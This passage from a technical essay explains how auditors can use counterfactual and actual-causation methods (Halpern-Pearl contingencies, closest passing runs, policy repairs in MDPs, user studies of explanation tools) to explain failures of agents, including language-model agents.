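Now let the second pump be an automatic backup. It runs in every step in which the agent does not pump, unless the agent disables it for that step (d). The failed run is

{p} {p} {p} {d}^ω

The backup never ran. The table shows what different changes in step 2 would have done.

| Change in step 2 | Backup in step 2 | Level after steps 1, 2, 3 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
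| none | idle | 1, 2, 3 | overflow |
| d on | idle | 1, 2, 3 | overflow |
| p off | runs | 1, 2, 3 | overflow |
| p off and d on | idle | 1, 0, 1 | passes |
| p off, backup held idle by force | idle | 1, 0, 1 | passes |

The closest passing runs differ from the failed run by the double change in the fourth row, made in step 1, 2 or 3. The temporal cause is therefore "p was on or d was off" in each of the first three steps. An auditor who reads this might blame the agent for leaving the backup enabled, although all the water came from the main pump.

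The last row isolates the main pump's contribution, although the system could not have produced that run. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, call the kind of assumption made in that row a contingency. They accept that an effect may not depend on its cause in the actual situation, and ask whether it would if certain other variables were held fixed.

In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact. Removing Billy's throw doesn't save the bottle, whatever facts we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits it.

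In Halpern's modified definition, an event or a set of events is a cause if it meets three conditions:

- The events and the effect both happened.
- The effect disappears if we give the events some other values and hold some set of other variables at their *actual* values.
- No smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

Pumping in step 2 meets the conditions for being a cause if we keep the backup idle, as it was in the run. Leaving the backup enabled in step 2 does not meet them, because the main pump was running in that step anyway. The pair "pumped and left the backup enabled" fails the last condition because pumping is enough by itself.

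Earlier versions of the definition allowed contingencies that never occurred, such as "suppose Billy had not thrown", and needed extra conditions to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. In a case from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C uses another gun to shoot a prisoner. This case showed that the original conditions were too weak.

| Version | Values that held variables may take | Two pumps on together | A's loading of the unused gun |
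| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original, 2001 | any, with a test that the cause still suffices | each pumping is a cause | a cause |
| updated, 2005 | any, with a stricter test | each pumping is a cause | not a cause |
| modified, 2015 | only the actual ones | the pair is the cause | not a cause |

The modified version is also the easiest to check, though still hard in the worst case. Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. One can quickly verify a given choice of variables to hold fixed, but no known method finds such a choice quickly.

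### Contingencies on infinite runs

Coenen and colleagues extend contingencies to lassos. In their example, an arbiter grants a request one step later. A user makes requests in steps 1 and 2 and receives a grant in step 2. To test whether the first request caused the user to receive a grant at some time, we remove that request. The second request then produces a grant in step 3, which it did not do in the actual run, so the effect remains. A contingency resets step 3 to no grant, as in the actual run. The effect then disappears, so the first request is a cause.

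Their construction makes one copy of the system for each position of the lasso. Every step moves to the next copy, and the last copy leads back to the start of the loop, so the current copy always shows which step of the actual run to compare with. Each output also gets an input that resets it to its value in the actual run. Because the copies in the loop recur, a finite machine can make infinitely many resets.

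In another of their examples, a machine raises an alarm one step after it receives a signal, and ignores signals while the alarm is on. The signal is on from step 2 onward, so the machine responds only to signals in steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. Allowing contingencies changes the cause of the alarm from "the signal was on at some time" to "the signal was on in some even-numbered step", which leaves out the signals the machine ignored.

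A reset changes the state as well as the output, and the construction identifies states by their outputs. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* therefore warns that contingencies give meaningful results only if every state has its own output label. Suppose the tank's only output is whether it has overflowed. Levels 0, 1 and 2 then have the same label, so the construction may replace level 2 with level 0. The overflow can disappear without any change to the agent's actions, so the analysis finds no cause. Coenen and colleagues point out that adding outputs can always make the states distinguishable. For the tank, reporting the level and which pump is running is enough.

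The model also has to show the backup starting one step before its water arrives, because the construction computes the next state before it resets any output. If the backup's status and the new water level appeared in the same state, a reset to "idle" would come too late to remove the backup's water from the tank. Similarly, Halpern and Pearl need separate variables for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" in the bottle story, because a model that records only the throws treats the two children alike.

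CORP, the tool that computes temporal causes, lets the user switch contingencies on and off. Running it both ways is a good check for backup causes. If the two computed causes differ, something else on the actual run would have produced the effect if the first cause had been absent.

### When holding things fixed misleads

A contingency can also produce a cause that nobody would accept. An engineer flips a railway switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives. If the model has a variable for each track, we can undo the flip while holding fixed that the train did not take the left-hand track. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival.

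Halpern's reply appeals to normality, the idea that some alternatives are too abnormal to consider. A train that stays off the left-hand track when the switch points left is less normal than what happened, so we should disregard that alternative. But the backup tank has essentially the same equations as the railway, since in both a second route takes over whenever the first is not in use. A backup that stays idle when it should start is also abnormal, so the same reply would imply that the main pump is not a cause.

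The two answers are compatible because an auditor may be asking either of two questions. If the auditor wants to know where the water came from, the contingency correctly identifies the main pump. If the question is what the agent could have done to prevent the overflow, the closest passing run gives the right answer, because the tank would still have overflowed if the agent had stopped the main pump without disabling the backup. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe make a similar distinction, using actual causes to establish accountability and contrastive explanations to find the smallest changes that avoid an outcome. A report on the tank should give both answers and state which question each one addresses.

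### An alarm that comes before the overflow

The earlier tank with one pump now has an alarm that sounds in any step that begins at level 2. In the failed run, the alarm sounds in step 3 and the tank overflows in step 4. Did the alarm cause the overflow?

The nearest runs without an alarm in step 3 leave out the first or the second pumping, and neither of them overflows, so the closest-run test counts the alarm as a cause of the overflow. Finkbeiner and Siber note that Lewis's account of causation has this defect. When one cause has two effects, the account treats the earlier effect as a cause of the later one. They show how to require in temporal logic that a cause precede its effect, but this doesn't help here, because the alarm came before the overflow. Temporal causes already respect the order of events in simple cases. Carelli and colleagues cite a result that if the formula for the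 effect uses "next" as its only temporal operator, the formula for the cause needs no more "next" operators than that.

The problem comes from allowing only runs the system could have produced as alternatives, a restriction that was useful elsewhere. Under it, the only way to silence the alarm is to change the pumping that set it off. Lewis's ranking of worlds would instead allow a small miracle that silences the alarm and leaves the pumping alone, and the tank would then overflow as before. An intervention has the same result without a miracle, because it replaces the rule "the alarm sounds at level 2" with "the alarm is off" and keeps every other rule.

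Definitions that accept only inputs as causes also avoid the error, since the alarm is an output. They help less with a language-model agent, because its messages are outputs of one step and inputs to the next. A note that reads "refund approved" may merely accompany a decision, or the agent may rely on it later. An investigator can test this by changing the note, keeping everything before it the same, and letting the agent continue. If the agent still pays the refund just as often, the note was only a sign of the decision.

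### Small changes that nobody expected

Suppose the tank has a drain, and opening it (v) empties the tank at the end of the step. The drain stayed closed throughout the failed run. Opening it in any of the first three steps would have prevented the overflow, so there are now six repairs of size one, three that omit a pumping and three that open the drain. The temporal cause becomes "p was on and v was off" in each of the first three steps, so the closed drain is as much a part of the cause as the pumping.

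The closed drain passes the but-for test, so no counterfactual test on its own will remove it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than structural equations and adds a theory of defaults. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote was enough for survival, just as either the lightning or the match was enough to start the forest fire. The equations have the same form, yet most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire and would not call the antidote a cause of the survival.

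In a later version by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, an alternative can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what happened. If the drain is normally closed, this rule excludes the three repairs that open it and keeps the three omissions. But if the plant's instructions require the agent to open the drain at level 2, leaving it closed was abnormal and belongs on the list. The auditor should take such defaults from documents that existed before the failure, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can remove an inconvenient cause.

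Several repairs may still tie after this filter. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. To change the result, eight of A's voters would have had to vote for B, and any eight would do. There are 24,310 such groups, each a cause under Halpern's modified definition, so a tool that displayed only one would give the auditor eight arbitrary names. A short, accurate explanation that covers all the groups is that at least ten of the seventeen voted for A.

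An analyst can detect ties by excluding each repair found and searching again until the distance increases. If counting all the ties is impractical, finding a second repair at the same distance is enough to show that the first is not the only closest one.

### A run that passes because the rule never applied

Change the specification to "the agent must not pump in a step that begins at level 2". The failed run breaks this rule in step 3. Leaving out any one of the three pumpings satisfies it, but for different reasons:

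| Pumping left out | Steps that begin at level 2 | Why the run passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | step 4 | the agent does nothing in step 4 |
| second | none | the rule never applies |
| third | step 3 | the agent does nothing in step 3 |

Without the second pumping, the run doesn't show how the agent behaves at level 2, which is what the rule is about. As with the aircraft software, the remedy is to search again, this time requiring that the rule's condition occur at least once, which rules out the middle row.

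A stricter check is whether the repaired run still causes the harm, judged by a description of the harm that is separate from the rule. For a rule about sensor readings, the check could use the calculated water level, and for a rule that forbids calling a payment tool, it could use the account balance. If the repaired run satisfies the rule but still causes the harm, the specification is faulty, which may matter more than the original failure.

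### But-for causes and closest-run causes

Parreaux and colleagues define a but-for cause as a smallest set of variables whose values we can change to make the effect disappear. Their own test considers *all* the nearest runs without the suspected cause, where distance is again the number of interventions.

With two-valued variables, the only way to change a given set of variables is to flip each one, so exactly one run at the smallest distance avoids the suspect. "All the nearest runs" and "some changed run" both refer to that run, so every but-for cause passes the closest-run test.

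The converse also requires minimality, which means that no smaller part of the suspect passes the test on its own. Suppose the suspect is the second and third pumpings of the original tank together. The run that omits both does not overflow, so the pair passes the closest-run test. But the pair is not a but-for cause, because omitting either pumping would have been enough to prevent the overflow. Parreaux and colleagues leave out minimality on purpose so that a suspect can count as a cause even if it contains something redundant. If we add it back, the two notions agree for suspects of this form.

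The two readings can give different results when a variable has more than two values, as the double-speed pump showed. An example that Halpern takes from Brad Weslake suggests that our intuitions fit the reading that requires only one of the nearest alternatives to remove the effect. Three switches each have positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp lights when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1, so the lamp is on. B's position seems to be a cause, since it matches C's. Moving B to 0 turns the lamp off, which makes B's position a but-for cause. But moving B to 1 makes it match A, and the lamp stays on. Both moves are single interventions, so B's position fails the test that requires all the nearest alternatives to remove the effect.

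It is intuitive to call a step a cause if some alternative to it would have prevented the failure, but this test is too easy to pass when there are many alternatives. A language-model agent could have written almost anything at a given step, including a request for human help, and for nearly any failure, at least one possible message would have prevented it. If every alternative had to prevent the failure, almost no step would count as a cause. A report is more informative if it lists the alternatives tested and the share that prevented the failure.

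These disagreements matter less when a single event passes the but-for test. Halpern proves that such an event is a cause under all three versions of the definition, provided that the test sets the event by intervention. Contingencies are needed only when no event passes.

### Similarity or intervention

Lewis published a theory of causation in 1973 along with his theory of counterfactuals. As Halpern and Pearl summarise it, C causes E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event depends on the one before it. This definition works for some cases with backups, including the backup tank. The arrival of the main pump's water in step 2 depended on the pumping. The overflow depended on that arrival, because if the water had failed to arrive while the pump was still switched on, the backup would have stayed idle and the tank would not have overflowed. The pumping is therefore a cause under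 Lewis's definition.

Tracing a chain of dependence from cause to effect fails when a backup cause is already in progress. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house, with fire A arriving first. The destruction did not depend on any event along fire A's path, because fire B would have burned the house anyway. Yet many juries would call fire A the actual cause. The destruction does depend on fire A under a contingency, such as firefighters arriving after fire A but before fire B.

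Chains of dependence can also count too many events as causes. Suppose that pumping sets off an alarm, the alarm makes an operator open the drain, and the open drain prevents an overflow. Each step depends on the one before, so by Lewis's rule the pumping caused the tank to stay safe.

One advantage of a similarity relation is that it can handle suppositions such as "had the agent eventually stopped retrying", which many different runs satisfy, whereas an intervention sets named variables to particular values. Lewis's approach also does not need a causal model to start with. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that their equations already contain causal knowledge. They reply that they aim to use general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, to answer questions about a particular fire, rather than to define causation in other terms.

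The approaches are formally closer than they appear in the debate. Halpern and Pearl note that replacing one equation and keeping the rest can be read as moving to the closest world in which the variable has its new value. On that reading, the equations provide the ordering of worlds that Lewis had to describe in terms of miracles and regions of agreement.

The strongest objection to interventions is that the result depends on the choice of variables. In the tank with two redundant pumps, the level rises if p or q is on. We can add a variable r for "q is running without p" and say that the level rises if p or r is true. The tank behaves as before. But r was false throughout the failed run, so we may hold it false, and switching off p in step 2 then prevents the overflow. The pumping by p is now a cause on its own, and the pumping by q is not part of any cause. Swapping p and q in these definitions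 would reverse the result, so if two companies had supplied the pumps, which one was at fault would depend on how we defined r.

Halpern defends the same manoeuvre in the forest fire example, because a modeller who adds such a variable is showing an interest in *how* the fire came about. Halpern and Pearl also consider it an advantage that people must argue about which model is better, as they do in court. That is reasonable if both sides can see the model, so an audit report should list the model's variables.

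Critics have also kept finding counterexamples to the definition, which is why it has three versions. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims to show that his is useful.

Coenen and colleagues, who work in verification, raise a more practical objection. They observe that a definition designed for finitely many variables can return infinitely many events as causes when applied to a system that never stops, and such a list explains little. They instead treat the cause as a property. Their definition keeps the interventions and contingencies but again needs a similarity relation, to decide which input sequences count as minimal changes. The best current definition for infinite runs therefore combines both approaches.

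### A checklist

The tests below start with the cheapest. For an agent that behaves randomly, each test needs repeated runs and a placebo.

1. Undo each change in the repair separately and keep the others. If the run still passes, that change was unnecessary and the search had not found a smallest repair.
2. Check that the rule's condition occurs in the passing run, and compare the run with a separate description of the harm.
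3. Exclude the repair and search again. If another of the same size appears, report what the repairs have in common.
4. Force each suspected event to a different value and leave everything before it unchanged. If the failure remains, the event may be a mere sign, or something else may have taken its place.
5. In the second case, remove likely substitutes together with the suspect. If only the joint removal works, look at whether the substitute was active in the failed run.
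6. If it was inactive, hold it inactive and remove the suspect alone. If the failure disappears, the suspect produced it, but preventing it would also have meant disabling the substitute.
7. Try several alternative values for the suspect and record how many of them remove the failure.
8. Redraw the model with one variable more or fewer and repeat the tests. If the cause changes, the report has to justify the choice of variables.

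## What an auditor can conclude from the explanation

An auditor who has found a closest passing run and tested each way it differs from the failed run knows what would have prevented one failure. Most audits have a further purpose, such as deciding whether to retrain the agent or let it keep operating. For that, the auditor has to infer the agent's policy from a single run, then use the policy to predict how the agent will behave.

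### From a repaired run to a changed policy

The tank's agent pumps at levels 0, 1 and 2. As the first look at the tank showed, no policy based only on the level can produce any of the three closest passing runs. Changing a single decision of the policy does prevent the overflow, but it leads to different runs:

| Changed decision | Resulting actions | Highest level | Steps that differ from the failed run |
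| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| do nothing at level 0 | { }^ω | 0 | 3 |
| do nothing at level 1 | ({p}{ })^ω | 1 | infinitely many |
| do nothing at level 2 | {p}({p}{ })^ω | 2 | infinitely many |

If we ranked these policies by how closely their runs resemble the failed run, the one that never pumps would rank first, because the failed run ends with the agent idle beside an overflowing tank. The third policy is probably what the tank's owner wanted, but its run never stops differing from the failed run. Measuring the distance between policies avoids this bias, since each of the three changes exactly one decision.

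The policies returned by the search for the fewest changed actions don't solve the problem. In the method of Lally and colleagues, such a policy chooses an action for each combination of state and time step, so it can pause at level 0 in step 1 and pump at level 0 in step 2. These choices can help explain one run, but they don't provide a rule for later runs.

Parreaux and colleagues compare whole strategies in two-player games where one player tries to reach certain states and the other tries to avoid them. An auditor can treat the second player as everything the agent doesn't control, so a winning strategy works whatever happens. A set of states is a cause of a strategy's loss if all the closest strategies that avoid those states win. An explanation lists the decisions to change.

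How hard an explanation is to check depends on how distance is measured. One measure takes each run that one strategy allows, finds the nearest run of the other strategy by prefix distance, and uses the largest of these distances. Under this measure, checking a cause takes polynomial time. Another measure, the Hamming distance between strategies, counts changed decisions. Under this measure, checking whether an explanation makes only the necessary changes is coNP-complete. Given a smaller change that also wins, an auditor can quickly verify that an explanation is not minimal, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm minimality in every case. An auditor therefore needs a separate proof to conclude that an explanation is "the smallest change to the policy", and without one can conclude only that it is "a small change".

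Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest change to a strategy that brings the probability of a bad outcome below a limit. In their example, an impatient client applies for a loan without advice. The application contains an error 5% of the time, and the client then always ends up giving up. Otherwise, the bank approves half of the applications at once and returns the other half for reworking. At that point the client quits with probability 0.7, and the bank rejects 20% of the applications that are resubmitted. The probability of ending without a loan is

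0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.411

The method changes one decision, lowering the probability of quitting after a request for rework from 0.7 to 0.14. This brings the total to 0.198, below the limit of 0.2. The method minimises the sum of three numbers: how many states have a changed decision (here 1), the average change over all states (0.14) and the largest change in any state (0.56). Minimising only the first would ignore the size of a change, and minimising only the last would allow changes in every state.

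This approach concerns the probability of failure in new runs, so it needs no assumption about what the same luck would have produced. In Parreaux and colleagues' terms, the explanation is forward-looking. It also shows when a gradual change would not help. If the tank's agent pumped at level 2 only one time in a hundred, it would keep returning to level 2 and eventually overflow the tank with probability 1, so the probability of pumping there must be 0 to meet the specification.

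Kobialka and colleagues solved problems based on real loan applications in about a second on average. But on the largest of ten models built from music-streaming sessions, 300 of 1,100 searches ran out of time, including every search with a limit of 0.2 or 0.3. The method also assumes that one can change the choice in one state without changing the others. A neural network doesn't store a separate choice for each state, so training it to stop at level 2 may alter what it does at level 0, and the auditor has to test the retrained agent again.

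### Mistakes and bad luck

Suppose an agent can drain a tank through valve A, which opens 99 times in 100, or valve B, which opens 90 times in 100. It chooses A, the valve sticks, and the tank overflows. If the valves fail independently, B would have saved this run with probability 0.9, so replacing A with B is a very good one-action repair. But an agent that always used B would overflow the tank ten times as often as one that always used A.

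The agent made the best choice given what it knew. Its choice looks wrong in the explanation only because the search uses the fact that A stuck, which the agent didn't know. The method of Tsirtsis and colleagues uses this hindsight by design, since it looks for the best actions given the luck inferred from the recorded run. An auditor can therefore use the explanation to learn what would have prevented the overflow, but not to judge whether the agent made a mistake.

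To answer the second question, an auditor can compare both actions from the moment of the decision, redrawing the random outcomes and using only what the agent could have known then. In an MDP, the auditor uses the ordinary transition probabilities instead of the counterfactual ones. With a simulator, the auditor runs both actions many times with new seeds. The original action counts as a mistake only if it does worse in this comparison. Measuring the success of the repair alone isn't enough, because B succeeds 90% of the time but A succeeds 99% of the time.

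Luck can also hide mistakes. An agent that recklessly chose B would still meet the safety specification in nine runs out of ten, so an auditor who studies only failed runs sees a biased sample of decisions. The auditor should apply the same comparison to some runs that passed.

### When the task is at fault

Sometimes no change to the agent would help. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) describes a driver who has to deliver meat to a butchery and coffee beans to a coffee shop. The goods and the truck are at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and can't walk to the truck because the roads between them have no pedestrian access. No plan can succeed, so there is no passing run to compare with the failed one.

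They therefore change the planning problem. The user decides which changes are allowed, for example to the starting situation, the rules for the actions or the goal. A counterfactual scenario is a problem that has the desired property and takes the fewest allowed changes to reach. It comes in two versions:

- In an *existential* scenario, at least one successful plan has the property. Starting the driver at the depot is enough to make the deliveries possible.
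- In a *universal* scenario, every successful plan has the property, and at least one successful plan exists. If the truck must return to the depot after its deliveries, one can add the return to the goal.

The existential version makes safe behaviour possible, whereas the universal version guarantees it for any agent that completes the task. The agent that wrongly refunded €80 could already have refused, so the existential version requires no change. The universal version might require blocking the payment tool for purchases more than 30 days old, which would also work for the next agent, whatever its policy.

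Gigante and colleagues' guarantee covers only "successful" plans, meaning those that reach the goal, so it does not cover an agent that breaks the rule and then fails to finish its task. An auditor who cares about such cases has to include unfinished runs in the requirement. The computation needed for the search is seldom an obstacle in principle, because finding a scenario is often no harder, in the worst case, than finding a plan for the original problem.

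### How often the failure happens

An auditor cannot tell from the closest passing run how often the failure occurs, because that run would look the same whether the failure occurs in every second run or once in a million. A model checker's counterexample has no frequency either, since it proves only that the failure is possible in the model.

An auditor needs repeated runs to estimate how often the system fails. If one of 1,000 independent test runs failed, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends from about 0.003% to 0.56%. This interval applies to normal use only if the tests resemble it. Testers who look for inputs that cause failures learn little about how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

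If the failure was rare, a passing replay of the failed run with the corrected agent is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the uncorrected agent would probably have passed too. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. An explanation can reduce the number of runs needed by showing where to test. If the failure requires the agent to open an outdated policy, the auditor can start every run from that point and estimate separately how often agents reach it.

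### What people learn from these explanations

An explanation also has to help the person who reads it. Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER, their method of searching for repaired action sequences, on 60 non-experts. Each participant studied ten crashes of a simulated car. One group's explanations named an action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other group's named only the action. Both groups then diagnosed nine new crashes without help.

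Seeing the repair did not make people more accurate. The group that saw it found the right action in 42.6% of cases, compared with 42.2% for the group that did not, and found a change that would have prevented the crash in 17.0% of cases, compared with 18.5%. But the group that saw the repair rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported significantly more confidence in its understanding of the agent.

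The test was demanding in one respect, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, whereas an auditor has an explanation of the crash under investigation. The result is still a reason to doubt that people who have read a few explained failures can predict the rest, even if they feel able to.

*RACCER* (2023), an earlier method by the same researchers, produced a better result. It explains an agent's action by showing a nearby situation, reachable through the agent's own actions, in which it would have acted differently. The final analysis covered 121 people who studied agents in a small grid game. Those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agents' actions with 76.2% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for those who saw explanations from an older method (p = 0.0185). When asked which of two agents suited a given goal, the RACCER group chose correctly 53.2% of the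 time and the other group 58.6%. This difference was not significant, and both rates were close to guessing.

The older method was a weak baseline. In computer tests on the same game, only 58% of its example situations led the agent to take the action they were supposed to illustrate, compared with all of *RACCER*'s. Every group received explanations, so the five-point gain could mean that good examples help or that wrong ones mislead.

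*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) reports two user studies of a tool called COViz. The tool makes a simulated car take its second-best action, lets it continue under its own policy for seven steps, and shows the result next to what the car actually did. Participants judged which of two goals the agent prioritized, such as speed or changing lanes. One group saw only videos of the agent, with no other explanation. The first study had 115 participants, who each saw one type of explanation, and the second had 49, who each saw all three types.

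| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction (1–7), first study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| videos only | 0.31 | – | 5.4 |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.9 |
| bars showing the reward the agent expected from each goal | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| COViz and bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

People did clearly better with COViz and the bars together than with either alone. Amitai and colleagues describe each alone as better than random too, but neither reached the score of about 0.5 that guessing between two answers should give. The alternative run seems to have helped mainly when people could also see what the agent expected to gain.

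Participants' preferences ran counter to these results. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first, and 53% ranked the combination last. In the first study, the least accurate group had the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. An auditing team that chose a tool based on user preference could easily choose the wrong one.

There is less evidence from professional engineers. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, who found formal notation and verification tools' output hard to understand. In a separate experiment, 13 engineers with a background in formal methods assessed a model checker's raw output and then an explained version. Most found the explained version better and quicker to understand.

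That explanation highlights the faulty components, requirements and variables, so it resembles red dots on a trace more than a closest passing run. The experiment also had no control group, and a second look at a problem is usually easier than the first. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), the researchers' plan for the study, attributes this design to the cost of engineers' working time, which meant that few could take part.

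Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied offices and homes where automatic rules control devices. They asked 17 people to rank explanations of the form "the speaker is on because…" and "the speaker would be off if…", and measured only their preferences. Participants found the "because" wording much clearer (an average rating of 4.24 against 2.94) and rated the content about equally (3.53 against 3.65). They preferred "because" under time pressure and "would be… if" when they wanted to change something.

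An example from Trapp and colleagues shows that the smallest change may not be a useful one. Alice enters her living room in the evening and is surprised that the lamp is on. One rule switches it on after 5 p.m., and another switches it off when the room is empty. She can't control the time or the weather, so the tool's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This is true, and leaving the room empty is the smallest change available to her, but she wanted to be there. The useful change is to edit the 5 p.m. rule, which the search did not include among its alternatives.

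A failure can also come from the reward function used to train the agent. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a reward function learned from examples of good behaviour. Each explanation consists of part of a trajectory, an alternative from the same starting state, and the average reward of each. If the alternative swerves towards the next lane and has a lower average reward, an auditor may suspect that the function penalises swerving.

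Wehner and colleagues tested a neural network instead of people. After training on 800 such pairs, the network predicted the rewards of new trajectories, and its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.60 at most. It learned the most from pairs with a large difference in reward, while keeping the pairs short helped little or not at all. Wehner and colleagues warn that people may need short explanations more than a network does, because people can consider only a few features at once.

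None of these studies compared people who had a failed run and its closest passing run with people who had only the failed run. A suitable experiment would plant known faults in an agent and give auditors the log alone, the log with one repair, or the log with all the repairs tied for closest. It would record whether they located the fault and how long they took. It would also record how confident they were, because the ACTER study found an effect on confidence but not on accuracy.

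### What access each method needs

What an auditor can conclude also depends on what the developer provides.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| marking entries on the failed trace | the trace and the specification |
| closest passing run or temporal cause from a model checker | the failed run and a complete model or the program's code |
| fewest changed actions in an MDP | the log, the transition probabilities or enough runs to estimate them, and an assumption about the noise |
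| repaired action sequences in a simulator | the simulator and the seed or recorded chance events |
| smallest change to a policy | the MDP and the policy's choice in every state |
| re-running a language-model agent | the same model version, settings and tools, the agent's full record, a restorable environment, and permission to repeat runs |
| alternative trajectories for a reward function | the reward function, a policy trained on it and a resettable environment |

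With only a log, an auditor can show where the run violated the specification and suggest which step was decisive, but can't confirm it. Ordinary paid access to the language model helps a little, because the auditor can send the model an edited record and see what it does next. The result applies to the failed agent only if the provider still offers the same version and the record includes everything the agent read, including any hidden instructions and its own earlier reasoning.

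If the developer doesn't want to share its systems, it can do the re-runs itself. The auditor should then set the list of edits, the number of repetitions and the placebos before seeing any results, so that nobody can stop at a convenient result. The auditor should also receive every run, including those in which the edit did harm.

A developer that wants its failures to be explainable has to save the model version, sampling settings, seeds, tool replies and snapshots of the environment while the agent is running, because some of this can't be recovered later. An auditor can ask whether the saved information will be enough before anything goes wrong.

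### Explainability as a requirement

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* treats the availability of an explanation as a system property that a model checker can verify. Finkbeiner and Siber illustrate this with a hiring system. In every round, a recruiter chooses a preferred job (accounting, sales or IT) and gender, and at the same time an applicant submits an application with one job and one gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match the recruiter's choices.

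In one version of the system, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference after the decision. In the other, the preference stays hidden. The requirement is:

G (¬offer → there are attribute values α and β such that K ((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

K means "the applicant knows that", which is true if the statement holds on every run that has looked the same to the applicant so far. So whenever the applicant gets no offer, the applicant must know of particular values that might have led to one. Similarity here uses the subset relation on both parties' choices, so the closest alternatives don't change the recruiter's preference.

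Suppose a woman applies for the IT job, but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If she sees this preference, she knows that applying for sales would have brought an offer and that such a round would have met the requirement. If she doesn't see it, she can rule out only the combination she tried, which leaves five. No single application would have succeeded in all five cases, so she can't tell what should have been different.

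Both versions give the same offers for the same choices, and the applicant has no more power over the outcome in one than in the other. They differ only in what she can learn from a rejection. The requirement also doesn't make the system fair. A recruiter who wanted a man for the IT job would still satisfy it, because the applicant would know that applying as a man would have brought an offer. That explanation is useless to her as advice, but it would be valuable evidence to an auditor looking for discrimination.

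The same idea can be used to test a log before deployment. The model includes the auditor as an agent who sees only what the log records, and the test requires that after every violation the auditor know some change that would have prevented it. For example, if either of two pumps can fill a tank, the log might show the water level but not which pump ran. After an overflow, the auditor knows that keeping both pumps off in the last step would have prevented it at that moment, so the log passes. But if only one pump was running, the auditor can't tell which one needed to stop. The log would therefore fail a stricter test that requires the auditor to know a *smallest* change, which would show that it needs an entry for each pump.

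Finkbeiner and Siber emphasise that no definition of explainability is correct for every purpose, and they intend their logic to express several. The computation limits the logic to finite models and, in practice, to small ones. A language-model agent is far too large, but the part of the system that determines what to log and whom to inform may be small enough.

### What a report should state

The report should state the assumptions behind the closest passing run, because the run is easy to misread without them. The table lists these assumptions for the original tank.

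| Item | Entry for the tank |
| --- | --- |
| Specification, and the harm it is meant to prevent | G ¬e, where e means that water has left the tank, confirmed from the calculated level |
| Alternatives | any sequence of actions by the agent; the tank and its pump stay as they are |
| Measure of similarity | subset relation on the agent's actions |
| All tied repairs, or what they share | leave out the first, second or third pumping; in every case the agent pumps exactly twice |
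| Tests of the cause | leaving out each pumping on its own prevents the overflow; the cause is all three pumpings together |
| Changes to the policy | do nothing at level 0, 1 or 2; only the last lets the tank fill to level 2 |
| Uncertainty | none within the model, since nothing is random; the policy overflows the tank every time it starts from level 0 |

For agents that act in a random environment, the last row needs the most work. The report should give a range for the probability that the repair would have succeeded, as Lally and colleagues calculate it, and the assumptions that narrow that range. If the report states the smallest number of changed actions, it should also give the reward threshold and confidence level used to calculate that number.

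For a language-model agent, the row should give the results of the edited runs and the placebos as counts. Suppose an edit succeeds in five of five re-runs and the placebo in two of five. If the edit had no effect, the seven successes would still be split this way one time in twelve. With several candidate edits, at least one such result is likely to appear by chance, so the auditor should also report how many edits were tried. The auditor should then test the promising edits on new runs, because the runs used to select an edit can't also be used to confirm it.
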